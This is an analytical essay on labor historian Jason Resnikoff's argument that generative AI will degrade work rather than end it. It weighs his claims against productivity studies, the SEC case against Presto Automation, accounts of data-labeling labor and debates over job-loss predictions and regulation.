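# Jason Resnikoff on generative AI, job-loss predictions and automation hype

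## Who is Jason Resnikoff, and what did Labor's End argue about automation?

Jason Resnikoff is an American labor historian who teaches contemporary history at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands. His main work, *Labor's End: How the Promise of Automation Degraded Work* (2022), is a history of how Americans talked about machines and jobs between the 1940s and the 1970s. Since early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he has applied the book's argument to generative AI, which learns from large amounts of data to produce text, images, video or code. He expects employers to use it to make many jobs worse, but doubts that it will end work. He also thinks that predictions of vanishing jobs help employers, and that poorly paid people do much of the labor that companies credit to AI. He bases these views on his account of what happened in American factories and offices after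 the Second World War.

Resnikoff came to the subject through union work. In *The Labor Movement Made Me a Labor Historian*, Resnikoff (2023) recalls that in the spring of 2014, when he was a third-year doctoral student at Columbia University studying war and memory, the campaign to unionize graduate workers changed his idea of what history was for. He organized for two years on Columbia's medical campus for a local of the United Auto Workers (UAW), which also represents university staff. Going from lab to lab, he explains in the University of Illinois Press's *Q&A With Jason Resnikoff, Author of Labor's End*, he came to see a workplace's technical arrangements as no more fixed than its politics. Meanwhile his father, who had worked in computing since 1966, was phoning him about the many press articles on automation that followed the 2008 recession. Resnikoff wanted to know which machines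 were replacing which workers, but found this the hardest thing to learn from the coverage. He completed a dissertation on automation and the meaning of work in 2019 and moved to Groningen in 2022, according to the University of Groningen's staff page.

### Ford's new word

Resnikoff prefers "mechanization", the older term for using machines in work, because it doesn't imply that human labor is disappearing. In WorkingNation's *Deep Dive*, a long feature on AI and jobs, he says that industrialists before the Second World War did not announce that each new machine meant less work. Nobody would have believed them, since factories were hiring immigrants as soon as they arrived at Ellis Island.

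Resnikoff traces the word "automation" to a 1946 remark by D. S. Harder, vice president of production at the Ford Motor Company, though others claimed to have invented it, as the urban planning scholar Chris Tilly (2022) notes in *The Robot Revolution That Never Came*, a review of *Labor's End*. Ford set up an Automation Department in 1947, only six years after signing its first contract with the UAW. Resnikoff's account centers on the job classifications in such contracts, which were named categories of job, each with its own duties and rate of pay. When new machinery came in, managers could say that an old classification no longer described the work and replace it with another. Calling the change "automation" made it seem to follow from technological progress rather than from a company decision, which made it harder for the union to contest.

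This is partly a claim about motive, which the dates alone cannot prove, because a carmaker retooling after the war had reasons to create such a department whether or not it had a union to fight. The claim about effect has better support. Tilly faults the book on other points but agrees that corporations have long used mechanization as a pretext for rewriting work rules.

Resnikoff finds that much of what was called automation on the shop floor was speedup, which means making the same workers produce more in the same time. His 2021 essay for Zócalo Public Square, *How 'Automation' Made America Work Harder*, quotes a 1950s autoworker: "All Automation has meant to us is unemployment and overwork." Some of what was called automation was relocation. In *Workers must challenge the narrative of tech progress*, he told the journalist Marta Checa that a visitor to a 1950s Cleveland factory might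 have thought the machines were doing most of the work. The visitor could not see the jobs that had already moved to the South, and would not have noticed that a man farther down the line was working harder for less pay.

Ford had also practiced deskilling, which means splitting a skilled job into simpler tasks that lower-paid workers can do, long before anyone there spoke of automation. Until about 1912, building a car took highly skilled mechanics; the assembly line let the company use semi-skilled labor. Resnikoff's general term for such changes is the degradation of work, meaning that relatively good jobs are made worse through lower pay, less skill, less control or a faster pace. Managers decided on each of these changes to the labor process, the tasks, tools, pace and supervision through which people do the work.

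### How the idea spread

The central concept of *Labor's End* is the automation discourse, Resnikoff's name for the postwar way of talking about new machinery as the inevitable abolition of human labor. In his 2024 *New Labor Forum* essay, *Contesting the Idea of Progress*, he gives it two causes. Unions had come out of the 1930s strong enough to threaten employers, and victory in the war, followed by a boom, had left Americans ready to believe their technology could do almost anything. Resnikoff treats the discourse as an ideology, a concept he learned from the historian Barbara J. Fields, one of his teachers at Columbia, who showed how ideas draw their power from material arrangements. Most of the people in the book believed what they said about automation, rather than knowingly spreading or seeing through a managers' lie, and some acted on that belief against their own interests.

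They ranged from a business consultant to student radicals. The consultant John Diebold, whose 1952 book popularized the word "automation", promised executives that machines would free their offices from human limits. The sociologist Daniel Bell expected a skilled white-collar "salariat" to replace the industrial working class. Walter Reuther, president of the UAW, worried about the transition and wanted retraining and a fairer division of the gains. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson also took up the theme. On the left, the philosopher Herbert Marcuse thought industrial labor was disappearing. So did the student radicals Todd Gitlin and Tom Hayden, who had members of Students for a Democratic Society try to organize the masses of workers they believed machines had displaced. Gitlin later admitted that they had failed to make a case for the "quantitative impact of cybernation", a term then used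 for computer-controlled production. Of the episodes Tilly retells from the book, this one comes closest to testing the prediction, because the organizers had every reason to find and count the displaced workers.

Resnikoff thinks the idea appealed so widely because it seemed to settle an old dispute about work and freedom. Aristotle had held that somebody must do the drudgery so that others could be free. If machines could do it, everyone could be free, and nobody would have to fight over who controlled the factory. The radical feminist Shulamith Firestone extended this hope to the home, where she wanted machines to take over housework and even childbearing. Resnikoff objects to the premise that work and freedom are opposites, because anyone who accepts it will wait for bad jobs to disappear instead of asking how to make them better. To his astonishment, the premise also led some postwar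 progressives to argue that slavery had been necessary in the past because people lacked modern machinery, whereas abolitionists had blamed the slaveholders.

He contrasts this with a smaller group who wanted society to value the work people were already doing. Martin Luther King Jr. told striking sanitation workers in Memphis in 1968 that "all labor has dignity", and the welfare-rights leader Johnnie Tillmon demanded a living wage for raising children and keeping house. His account ends in the early-to-mid 1970s, when strikes, sabotage and misery in the car plants made it hard to claim that factory work was disappearing or improving.

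### What Resnikoff concedes and what reviewers dispute

Resnikoff says in the book's conclusion that he does not deny that machines replace people. He repeated this to Checa, adding that he is no Luddite and that some jobs, such as mining, may suit a machine better than a person. In his Zócalo essay, he acknowledges that employers in car making, coal mining and meatpacking sometimes managed with fewer workers, which he attributes to one employee doing the work of two. In offices, however, the number of clerks kept growing after computers arrived.

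One person may do "the work of two" because a machine has taken over half the task or because the foreman has doubled the pace, and output per hour rises equally in both cases. Tilly thinks Resnikoff puts far too much weight on speedup and that his concessions are "hard to spot" among the arguments on the other side. By Tilly's calculation, inflation-adjusted value added per American manufacturing worker more than doubled between 1947 and 1974, and more than doubled again by 1997. Some of that reflects a shift from making clothes to making microchips, and some may be speedup. Tilly credits most of the rise to better technology without offering a breakdown, but the judgment is hard to reject because people in 1997 were not working four times as hard as people in 1947.

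Resnikoff's own reasoning about the present strengthens the objection. In the Zócalo essay, he argues that if machines were taking over people's work, labor productivity should be growing, and he cites government figures showing that its average growth was about 60 percent lower in 2005 to 2018 than in 1998 to 2004. This test is fair, and applying it to manufacturing in the decades that *Labor's End* covers suggests that a good part of what managers called automation did save labor.

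Tilly also explains how that can be true even though, in many of Resnikoff's cases, employment held steady or rose after firms installed new equipment. Economists distinguish a substitution effect, in which machines replace workers, from an output effect, in which cheaper production lowers prices, sales grow and the firm hires. Suppose that 1,000 workers make 1,000 cars a week, and new machines halve the labor needed for each car. If the lower price raises sales to 2,500 cars, the plant needs 1,250 workers. New equipment also breaks down often in its first years, which delays the labor savings. Rising employment therefore refutes the prediction that jobs would disappear, but it doesn't show that the machines saved little labor.

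Growth in the total number of jobs also doesn't protect the workers whose jobs are automated. The economist Daniel Gross, whom WorkingNation interviewed alongside Resnikoff, studied telephone operators who lost their work to automatic switchboards in the first half of the twentieth century. A decade later they were less likely to have a job, and those who had one were more likely to be in a lower-paying occupation. Older operators fared worst. Machines did replace these workers, which a reader who took from *Labor's End* only the slogan that automation is an ideology would not expect.

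In his review of *Labor's End*, the historian of technology Andrew L. Russell praises the archival research and the starting point, that "automation" was something people fought over and never a neutral description of engineering. He finds the author's sympathies plain from the first page, where Resnikoff thanks the UAW, and sees no interest in the problems of managers trying to keep a firm alive against competitors. He also warns readers not to expect data on how widely industries adopted the new tools, or any attempt to measure productivity. The lack of data matters more than Resnikoff's sympathies. Resnikoff has ample evidence for what people said about automation and for what some workers went through, but case studies cannot show how often new machinery meant speedup and how often it simply saved labor.

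### From automation to AI

*Labor's End* ties the automation discourse closely to one country and one period. Resnikoff considered how far that discourse extends beyond them in "Whence Automation? The History (and Possible Futures) of a Concept", an article written with the historian Salem Elzway for the journal *Labor*. In an interview that the Labor and Working-Class History Association posted as *'Whence Automation'* (2024), the labor historian Nelson Lichtenstein, who had sat on Resnikoff's dissertation committee, asked them both whether employers had used the same kind of talk in other times and places. He also asked whether the management of people, more than any machine, now drives exploitation in most American workplaces, and whether Walmart has become a more typical employer than General Motors. If it has, a concept modeled on the car plant will explain less about a shop or a warehouse,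 where a manager can exploit workers without any story about progress. In *Listen to Salem Elzway to Understand How Elites Have Used Automation*, the historian Rosemary Feurer (2024) notes that Elzway stresses the political uses of the term against workers.

Resnikoff counts three waves of automation talk: the postwar one, a second from the late 1980s to the early 1990s, and the present. Tilly, writing shortly before ChatGPT appeared, observed that Americans in the first wave mostly expected robots to make life better, while those in the third mostly expect disruption. The belief that automation will come regardless of what anyone decides has persisted, and Resnikoff attacks it in his writing on AI.

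That writing began with two pieces in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*. "The Weakness of Labor, Not Automation, Is the Greatest Challenge Facing Workers" (March 25, 2023) calls automation "more ideology than technology" and argues that optimists and pessimists both look at the workplace from management's point of view. "How Basic Income Became the Pessimist's Utopia" (May 17) discusses a book about cash transfers as a substitute for the welfare state. The *Washington Post* published the most concise version of the argument, "AI Won't Kill Our Jobs--But It Will Make Them Worse", on June 19. Resnikoff and the writer R. H. Lossin then published an article in *The Nation* in February 2024.

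The 2024 *New Labor Forum* essay is the fullest statement, and *Jacobin* reprinted it that November as *The Problem With AI Is About Power, Not Technology*. *Salem Elzway and Jason Resnikoff on Automation* (2024), an 81-minute episode of the podcast Peoples & Things from the same month, covers the article the two wrote together. Most of the later sources are interviews. On April 10, 2025, when AI imitations of Studio Ghibli's animated films were spreading widely online, an Indian newspaper released the podcast episode *What does Generative AI mean for the working classes?* (2025), with Resnikoff as the guest. WorkingNation's feature is undated but draws on reports from 2025. Checa's interview, *Jason Resnikoff, US labour historian* (2025), first appeared in the labor magazine *Equal Times* on November 27, 2025, and Brave New Europe later reposted it.

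## What does Resnikoff expect AI to do to jobs?

Resnikoff expects work to continue, but he thinks much of it will get worse if employers can use technology however they please. He told WorkingNation that government rules and strong unions could make the same jobs better. He sees employers using AI to degrade work in two ways. They break up skilled jobs and raise the pace, and they hide poorly paid people behind services that seem automatic.

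### Breaking up skilled jobs

The argument about skill comes from Harry Braverman, a Marxist political economist who published *Labor and Monopoly Capital* in 1974. His thesis was that as industrial capitalism develops, employers divide craft work into smaller tasks and extend factory methods to more kinds of work. In *Contesting the Idea of Progress*, Resnikoff writes that this thesis "still holds". Dividing work this way can save employers money even when a machine saves no labor. Suppose a writer earns $50 an hour for a 40-hour week, but only 10 of those hours need a writer's skill. If software lets the employer give the other 30 hours to someone paid $20 an hour, the weekly wage bill falls from $2,000 to $1,100, even though the total hours stay the same.

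Resnikoff's main precedent for AI is the computerization of office work. From the 1950s, computer makers and employers introduced computers to cut clerical payrolls. The machines read punched cards, so employers hired many poorly paid women to punch them on key-punch machines. By his account, these jobs replaced skilled secretarial and clerical ones, and the number of clerks kept growing while the work became faster and more monotonous. In the last quarter of the twentieth century, employers gave middle managers desktop computers and persuaded them to do their own typing, filing and correspondence, which one consultant called the "bourgeoisification" of clerical work.

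Resnikoff counts both key-punching and the desktop computer as degradation. Key-punching moved work to lower-paid workers. The desktop computer shifted it to higher-paid workers and companies stopped paying clerks to do it, which is closer to job loss than to deskilling, at least for the clerks.

Resnikoff expects generative AI to repeat the key-punch stage in white-collar jobs that once seemed safe from machines. His example is Genesis, a writing tool that Google pitched in 2023 to the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and News Corp. Google said that Genesis could not replace journalists and would suggest headlines and other writing styles. Resnikoff thinks such a tool would suit an employer who wanted to deskill the job by having software write a draft and a lower-paid worker finish it. Screenwriters feared the same before their 2023 strike. Genesis is weak evidence, though, because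 a sales pitch shows only what a publisher might do with a tool, and Resnikoff doesn't name a newsroom that did it.

Resnikoff has a stronger case on supervision, which he considers the most "revolutionary" part of the change. He writes that digital platforms are not very good workers but are "very effective bosses", because they let an employer time every task and press for more, as Amazon does in its warehouses and ride-hailing companies do with drivers. In *The Hidden Human Labor Behind AI*, Jaffe interviewed Craig Gent, who studied such workplaces from the workers' side for the book *Cyberboss*. Gent describes handheld scan guns that direct warehouse workers from task to task and track them. The data is used in calculations that help determine whether they keep their jobs. Neither the workers nor the supervisors Gent met could tell how the system set its targets. This is the old practice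 of speedup, and it doesn't require generative AI. According to a *New York Times* report that WorkingNation cites, some programmers now feel a similar pressure to work faster alongside AI that does tasks they used to do themselves.

### What the productivity studies measured

Resnikoff accepts that language models raise output per worker. He argues that they "compel workers to work faster" or simplify the work so that people outside the study can do it, rather than simply taking over work that people used to do. He cites two results from a Stanford review of the field. Consultants using the language model GPT-4 became 12.2 percent more productive, and call-center workers using AI processed 14.2 percent more calls. The original papers only partly support his reading.

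Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues ran the experiment on the consultants with Boston Consulting Group and reported it in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), first circulated in 2023. They randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short guide to prompting it. About half developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 small tasks, such as segmenting the market and drafting a press release. Those without AI completed 82 percent of the tasks, while those with AI completed 91 to 93 percent. The 12.2 percent figure is the relative difference between these completion rates. It measures how much of a set exercise people finished in one sitting, not their output on the job.

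Consultants with GPT-4 also worked about 25 percent faster, and human graders scored their answers roughly 30 percent higher. GPT-4 was doing part of the job, since speedup cannot easily explain this result. Strong performers could earn recognition that counted toward their bonuses, but the group without AI had the same incentives, and people who merely hurry don't usually produce better work.

GPT-4 did less well on a brand-strategy case that the researchers had designed to be too hard for it, in which the answer depended on clues in interview notes. Without AI, 84.5 percent of consultants got the case right. The share fell to 70.6 percent with GPT-4, and to 60 percent among those who had also received the prompting guide. A firm that had used GPT-4 to hand such cases to less skilled staff would probably have gotten more wrong answers.

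Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 call-center agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions for a large American software company by text chat rather than by phone. The company introduced an AI tool in stages, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. The tool suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. With it, agents solved nearly 14 percent more problems per hour on average, according to the 2023 working paper, or 15 percent more, according to a later version. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30 percent. The best agents gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations slipped slightly.

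Part of this looks like a faster pace. Agents finished each chat sooner and handled more chats per hour, sometimes several at once. Managers said that bonuses made up 20 to 40 percent of a typical worker's pay and usually depended on both chats per hour and the share of problems solved. But other findings suggest that the work became easier. Customers were more polite and less likely to ask for a supervisor, and fewer new agents quit. Evidence also suggests that agents were not deskilled in the sense of losing ability. When the software failed and offered no suggestions, agents who had used it still did better than they had before it was introduced, which suggests that they had learned from it.

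Braverman described managers collecting workers' knowledge of a job so that the firm would depend less on those workers. Resnikoff overlooks the detail in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study that best fits this description. The supplier of the chat tool marked which conversations came from top agents and trained the system on them, so the tool gave beginners suggestions based on how those agents handled customers. Agents with two months' experience and the tool performed as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether workers should be paid for supplying such data. They had no information on wages, total hiring or the skills of new recruits, so they could not test Resnikoff's claim about cheaper workers.

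More recent evidence strengthens the pattern among the best workers. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some customer-service agents at the Chinese retailer Alibaba an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. On average, agents worked faster and customers rated them higher, but customers were no less likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Weaker agents gained the most, while the top fifth received lower ratings and had more customers come back. The top agents also spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly in its later stages, so Ni and colleagues suspect that the tool disrupted routines that already worked.

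### Autor's case for wider access to skilled work

If a beginner with software can nearly match an expert, an employer has less reason to pay for the expert, but the beginner can do better work than before. The MIT economist David Autor emphasizes the benefit to beginners. WorkingNation quotes his view that AI, "if used well", can help restore the middle-skill jobs that automation and globalization hollowed out.

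Autor and Thompson develop a more guarded version in *Beyond Job Displacement*. They treat a job as a bundle of tasks, some needing expertise and some not, and argue that the effect on pay depends on which tasks the machine takes over. Wages rise when it takes over the simple tasks, because fewer people qualify for the harder work that remains, and fall when it takes over the expert tasks, because more people qualify.

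Autor and Thompson find that wages in 303 American occupations rose and fell with the expertise required between 1980 and 2018. Their main example compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Over about four decades, software took over the accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic and left them with difficult reconciliations. Their wages rose by 39 percent and their numbers fell by 32 percent. Scanners and software took over the skilled part of the inventory clerks' work, tracking and pricing, and left them with counting and stocking. Their wages fell by 13 percent while their numbers grew by 175 percent.

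Like the inventory clerks' jobs, those of Resnikoff's key-punch operators became more numerous but worse. The plentiful bad work he forecasts therefore does happen, but not always. The accounting clerks' jobs improved, and his forecast doesn't account for the people who were harmed because they could no longer get one.

Under this framework, AI could help some workers in a profession and hurt others. Senior programmers may earn more once AI writes the routine code, while junior programmers lose the tasks that justified hiring them. In medicine, AI could let nurse practitioners make diagnoses now reserved for doctors, which might raise nurses' pay and lower doctors'. A doctor could reasonably call this change deskilling, even though a nurse could call it a promotion. Much would depend on licensing rules, since Autor and Thompson expect medical associations to resist.

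The three workplace studies don't settle the disagreement between Autor and Resnikoff. Both would expect weaker workers' output to rise most, but they differ over who receives the money, and the studies measured performance rather than pay. Both arguments also assume that people keep part of the job. Autor and Thompson doubt that this will last in customer service, where teams of people and software may be a brief stage before full automation, as they were in chess. They also note that Amazon, whose inventory systems once simplified warehouse work, is trying to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots over the coming decades. Gent told Jaffe that exploiting people is cheaper than building and maintaining robots, but Amazon's plans suggest that this may not remain true.

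### People behind "automatic" services

Resnikoff's other mechanism does not require a capable machine. He borrows the term "ghost work" from the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri, who use it for human labor hidden behind a digital service that appears automatic. *AI Isn't a Radical Technology* (Lossin and Resnikoff, 2024) compares ghost work to the piecework that early industrial workers did at home, except that employers in North America and Europe now send the work to poorer countries.

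His best-documented case is Presto Automation, an American company that sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders. Resnikoff writes that workers in the Philippines processed more than 70 percent of the orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later investigated what Presto had told investors. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the version that Presto built itself and launched in September 2022 could only turn speech into text, and workers abroad, mainly in the Philippines and India, entered every order. A newer version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, completed some orders alone but needed a person about 70 percent of the time. In December 2023, most restaurants with Presto's own technology still had the older version, so Resnikoff's figure was, if anything, too low for that technology. Presto's largest customer used another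 supplier's system, for which the SEC gives no comparable figure.

Presto had told investors that its product eliminated human order taking. It also advertised "non-intervention" rates above 95 percent, which counted only interventions by restaurant staff. In January 2023 one executive complained to colleagues that the AI was "doing NONE of the work". Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product* (Perera, 2025) reports that the settlement involved no money. Investors bought Presto's assets in December 2024 and renamed the business Presto Phoenix. *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix* (Mira, 2025) reports that it kept selling the voice system. The case supports Resnikoff's charge of concealment, but the newer version did handle some orders by itself, so hidden workers can be a step toward automation as well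 as a substitute for it.

The evidence for the Madagascar case is less direct. Citing a 2022 report in *L'Humanité*, Resnikoff writes that several French supermarket chains boasted of using AI to spot shoplifters when workers in Madagascar were watching the security cameras for €90 to €100 a month. Lossin and Resnikoff credit the sociologist Antonio Casilli with the finding and add that hundreds of workers messaged the stores when they saw a theft. If the account is right, this is the same kind of deception as Presto's, but neither article cites a regulator's order or company document to support it.

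Resnikoff's account of Amazon's Just Walk Out, a system that lets shoppers leave a store without stopping at a checkout, is wrong on an important point. Citing an article by the sociologist Janet Vertesi, he says Amazon "admitted" that workers in India watched surveillance footage and drew up the bills by hand. Amazon has denied this, saying that computer vision produces the receipts and that employees label shopping data to improve the system. Amazon has an obvious interest in saying so, and its denial rules out people watching "live video" to make receipts but not people checking recordings afterward, so it is unclear how much human review the system needed. Amazon removed the system from its large American grocery stores in 2024, but it was still selling it to smaller shops, stadiums and hospitals, as Del Rey (2024) reported that April.

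### People who label data

Resnikoff treats labeling data and secretly performing a service as evidence of the same thing, but they are different jobs. Amazon says its employees were labeling data. Presto's original system would have stopped taking orders if the order takers in Manila had logged off, whereas a finished language model keeps answering questions after its data labelers stop working. The labelers' pay and conditions may be just as bad as the order takers', but their existence doesn't show that a company has lied about what its machine can do.

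Citing the *Guardian*, Resnikoff writes that contract workers in Kenya earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour labeling text and images of violence, self-harm and child abuse for OpenAI, and that several asked the Kenyan government to investigate. Researchers have described similar conditions elsewhere in the industry. James Muldoon of the University of Essex, who visited a data-labeling company operating in Kenya and Uganda, told Jaffe that the workplace was close to a "digital sweatshop".

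Resnikoff misdescribes what such workers contribute when he writes that human beings "pre-trained" ChatGPT by teaching and correcting it as it took in text. Pre-training works without human labels. As Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain, a model processes an enormous amount of ordinary text and learns to predict each next word, so the text itself supplies the right answer. Workers contribute at a later stage, called fine-tuning. For example, they may rank several answers to the same question, and developers use the rankings to train the model toward the kind of answer people prefer. Pre-training does depend on the labor of everyone who wrote the text, usually for other purposes and without payment from the AI company. Resnikoff's wording therefore blurs the difference between the claims of a union trying to organize labelers and those of an author seeking payment for a book.

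The sociologist Julian Posada has published the most detailed recent account of labeling, *Platform Extractivism* (October 2026), based on interviews with 38 data workers, most of them Venezuelan, and on web traffic and labeling instructions. An excerpt, *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026), describes a couple, a computer science teacher and an administrative technician, who returned to Venezuela with their two children after losing their income in Colombia during the pandemic. Their 13-year-old son opened an account on the platform Hive and earned 18 cents labeling images of roads and cars. Soon the whole family was working, and on their best day, in December 2020, they made $20. Within months, rates had dropped so far that they no longer earned the $5 a week on Hive that they needed to withdraw their money.

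The parents had already lost their occupations to an economic crisis, not to AI breaking up skilled jobs, and the platforms were one of the few ways to earn dollars. Posada argues more broadly that the industry depends on such inequalities between countries, which explains the low pay better than Braverman's theory does. But the family's story predates ChatGPT and mostly concerns images, so it cannot show what labelers for the newest models earn.

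That workforce now includes professionals. Hendrix (2026) introduces the interview *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* by summarizing Posada's argument that gig-style terms are spreading "even to doctors and lawyers". This only partly fits Resnikoff's forecast. A lawyer who checks a model's legal answers for a fee per task has not lost any skill, because the company is paying for that skill. But the work can still be worse than a job at a law firm if it comes without a salary, a steady supply of tasks or any say over the fee.

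## How do predictions of job loss help employers, and what should workers do?

Resnikoff thinks predictions of mass job loss help employers with labor discipline, which means getting workers to accept their terms. People accept poor terms more readily when they expect to lose the work altogether, and he thinks the predictions encourage that expectation. Lossin and Resnikoff write that the promise of replacement "plays a central role in the maintenance of employers' power over workers."

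### "A story about technology"

In *Contesting the Idea of Progress*, Resnikoff uses a definition of AI from Margaret Boden, a leading scholar of the field, who describes it as making "computers do the sorts of things that minds do". Many different techniques fit that description. Facial recognition, translation and staff scheduling may all use some machine learning, but Lossin and Resnikoff think it makes no more sense to treat them as one technology than to call everything with copper wire in it "wiring". Resnikoff concludes that AI is often "a story about technology".

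This part of the argument works better for scheduling software than for language models. A single language model can translate, write code and summarize a contract, so it is accurate to describe one technology spreading through many occupations. The rest of the argument holds, because someone still chooses where to use the model and on what terms.

Resnikoff then argues that talk of AI as one advancing force hides those choices. Lossin and Resnikoff imagine software that makes parole violations easier to detect. People would see a technical improvement and might not notice that the authorities had begun to police parolees more harshly. Similarly, suppose an insurer buys claims-sorting software and cuts a team from 20 people to 15. If managers present the cut as their own decision, the team can ask who chose the software, why each person now handles more claims and where the savings go. But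 those questions sound like complaints about progress if managers say that AI is transforming insurance.

Predictions of job loss may make workers who object look backward, and may lead workers to settle for less because they fear that a machine will replace them. Resnikoff's best evidence concerns the fear of looking backward. In 1957, senior officials from ten of the largest American unions met to discuss automation. Sylvia Gottlieb of the Communications Workers of America reported that they were unsure whether automation was the revolution employers described, but worried that the labor movement would become known as "weepers". She concluded that unions should acknowledge automation's "tremendous benefits" as well as its problems. The prediction could therefore affect what officials were willing to say even if they didn't believe it. Resnikoff offers no equally direct evidence about the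 fear of replacement, such as a wage settlement that workers accepted because managers had talked about AI.

### The view from management

In his March 2023 essay for Jacobin, Resnikoff says that enthusiasts and doomsayers share "the perspective of management". He means that both take higher output per worker as proof that the work requires less labor, and overlook speedup, in which employers make people work faster. Optimists who promise leisure and pessimists who predict unemployment then argue about what to do with people employers no longer need, and have little reason to ask who set the pace of work.

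Basic income, a regular payment from the state to people whether or not they work, is one response to predictions of job loss. In "How Universal Basic Income Became the Pessimist's Utopia" (Jacobin, May 2023), Resnikoff reviews *Welfare for Markets*, a history of the idea by Anton Jäger and Daniel Zamora. He begins with its odd mix of supporters, who include the anarchist David Graeber, the free-market economist Milton Friedman and Mark Zuckerberg. In the book's account, cash transfers appealed to a right that disliked democratic management of the economy and to a left that had given up on socialism. According to "Cash, Not Control", a review of the book in The Daily Economy, postwar observers who thought machines were ending work concluded that governments should hand out purchasing power instead of creating jobs.

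The history fits Resnikoff's complaint about pessimism, since someone who expects work to vanish may ask only for compensation and leave employers in charge of the jobs that remain. But a basic income could also weaken the threat of replacement, because workers who had one could afford to refuse a bad job or stay on strike longer.

### Can a useful prediction be true?

A telephone company that warned its operators that automatic switchboards would take their jobs might have frightened them into accepting lower pay, and the warning would have been correct. Whether a prediction helps employers is therefore weak evidence of whether it is accurate.

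In Jacobin's *The Bosses' Oldest Dream* (2026), an excerpt from the book *Obsolete*, Garrison Lovely agrees that discipline is part of automation's appeal. Lovely traces the idea to Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century computer pioneer, who valued machines as a check on "the idleness, or the dishonesty of human agents". But Lovely also thinks that employers really want to replace people. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who talks to many chief executives, told Lovely that they will automate jobs "as fast as they possibly can". In a 2025 World Economic Forum survey of more than 1,000 large employers, over 40 percent planned to cut their workforce by 2030 because of automation. Such plans can fail, but they suggest that employers are not just bluffing when they talk about replacing workers.

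Lovely's book is also about how to stop the AI companies' race, so it uses the prospect of job loss as a reason to restrain them. Matt Weidinger of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank that also published *The AI Apocalypse Can Wait*, accused Democrats in November 2026 of invoking an AI apocalypse to justify costly benefits. Nuno Teles's position is the closest to Resnikoff's. His Jacobin piece *AI Isn't Coming for Our Jobs. It's Coming for Our Wages* (2026) urges the left to reject both the job-apocalypse predictions and Luddism, and to fight over wages and conditions.

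The fact that job-loss predictions help employers doesn't prove that people make them for that purpose. Resnikoff writes that the mystification around AI is "not accidental" and serves capital, which is hard to reconcile with his view that most people who spread the postwar idea of automation believed it. Some of today's most prominent predictions come from people who sell AI. Merchant (2026), in *The real AI jobs apocalypse*, names Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, and says that after three years of their forecasts AI is mostly making workers miserable rather than replacing them by the million. Such forecasts can help an AI company find customers and investors whether or not they frighten workers. Presto, for instance, made its claims about eliminating order takers to investors.

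*America Isn't Ready for What AI Will Do* (2026) reports that the heads of Walmart, Amazon and Ford had talked freely about AI and jobs, but a few months later they declined or ignored requests for interviews. In October 2025, the day after the *New York Times* revealed Amazon's plan to automate hundreds of thousands of jobs, the public-relations chief of a multinational said, "We are so done speaking about this." If predictions of job loss reliably strengthened employers, these executives would have had less reason to stop talking. Resnikoff could answer that managers can still threaten workers with job loss inside the firm, where customers and voters don't hear it. That is plausible, but it would make his theory hard to test, because the theory would fit the evidence whether executives spoke publicly or not.

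Resnikoff is more convincing on how workers can respond to predictions of job loss than on whether those predictions are true. Even when a machine can do a job, managers decide whether to use it and who gets the savings, and workers can bargain over both. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* argues similarly that policies that weakened workers caused slow wage growth, and that technology is often a distraction from those policies.

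But Resnikoff gives unions no way to tell a bluff from a real threat. In 2024 he wrote that chatbots could not yet replace writers outright. In his later interview with WorkingNation, he said AI can now do "part of the job, if not the whole job" of programmers and screenwriters. A union that mistook a real threat for a bluff might hold out for better pay in jobs that were about to disappear instead of negotiating severance.

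### Extinction warnings and regulation

In 2023 more than 350 executives, researchers and public figures signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Lossin and Resnikoff are suspicious of such warnings too, and call them exaggerations that inflate the importance of the signatories' own inventions. They think calls to regulate AI also flatter the industry. If AI needs rules because it is escaping human control, they reason, then "it must truly be intelligent", and the industry really has made a revolution. They would rather ask why a few private individuals hold so much power.

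The step from "out of control" to "intelligent" is the weak point. A financial panic can escape everyone's control without having a mind. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, the writer and lawyer Matthew Butterick gives the example of the Grand Canyon, which a river and erosion produced without any intention. How dangerous software is depends on what it can do and what people connect it to. A warning may be true and still flatter the company that makes the software, just as a prediction of job loss may be true and still help an employer. Lossin and Resnikoff also relied on the limits of the systems they saw in early 2024, which later models have exceeded.

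Some regulation has nothing to do with runaway machines. In the Presto case, for example, the SEC enforced ordinary rules about honesty toward investors.

The *Nation* article says that regulating AI will not produce the change its authors want. Resnikoff's later remarks, including his comments to WorkingNation on government rules, allow a larger role for the state. In the 2025 interview with Checa, he asked who would deal with technological change if unions did not negotiate over it and the state did not "plan or regulate" it. These positions are compatible if the earlier objection applies only to laws that treat AI as an independent force. A law limiting the pace an employer could set with automated quotas would treat AI as a manager's tool. Resnikoff does not draw this distinction in either interview, so it is unclear whether he has changed his mind or only his emphasis.

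### The right to say no

Resnikoff's main remedy is for unions to bargain for some control over which machines an employer brings in and how workers use them, including the power to refuse. He told Checa that most unions treat new technology as something that just happens. He traces this to the postwar years, when the UAW retreated on "production standards", meaning a say over which machines were on the shop floor and how workers used them, in its 1950 contract with General Motors, known as the Treaty of Detroit.

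He doesn't blame unions for losing that fight, which he thinks they could not have won. He criticizes them for also giving up the analysis behind it and coming to agree that employers would build the better technological world. He asks Checa to imagine a young worker deciding whether to join a union, and suggests that a promise of eventual control over the workplace would inspire that worker more than a place in a retraining program.

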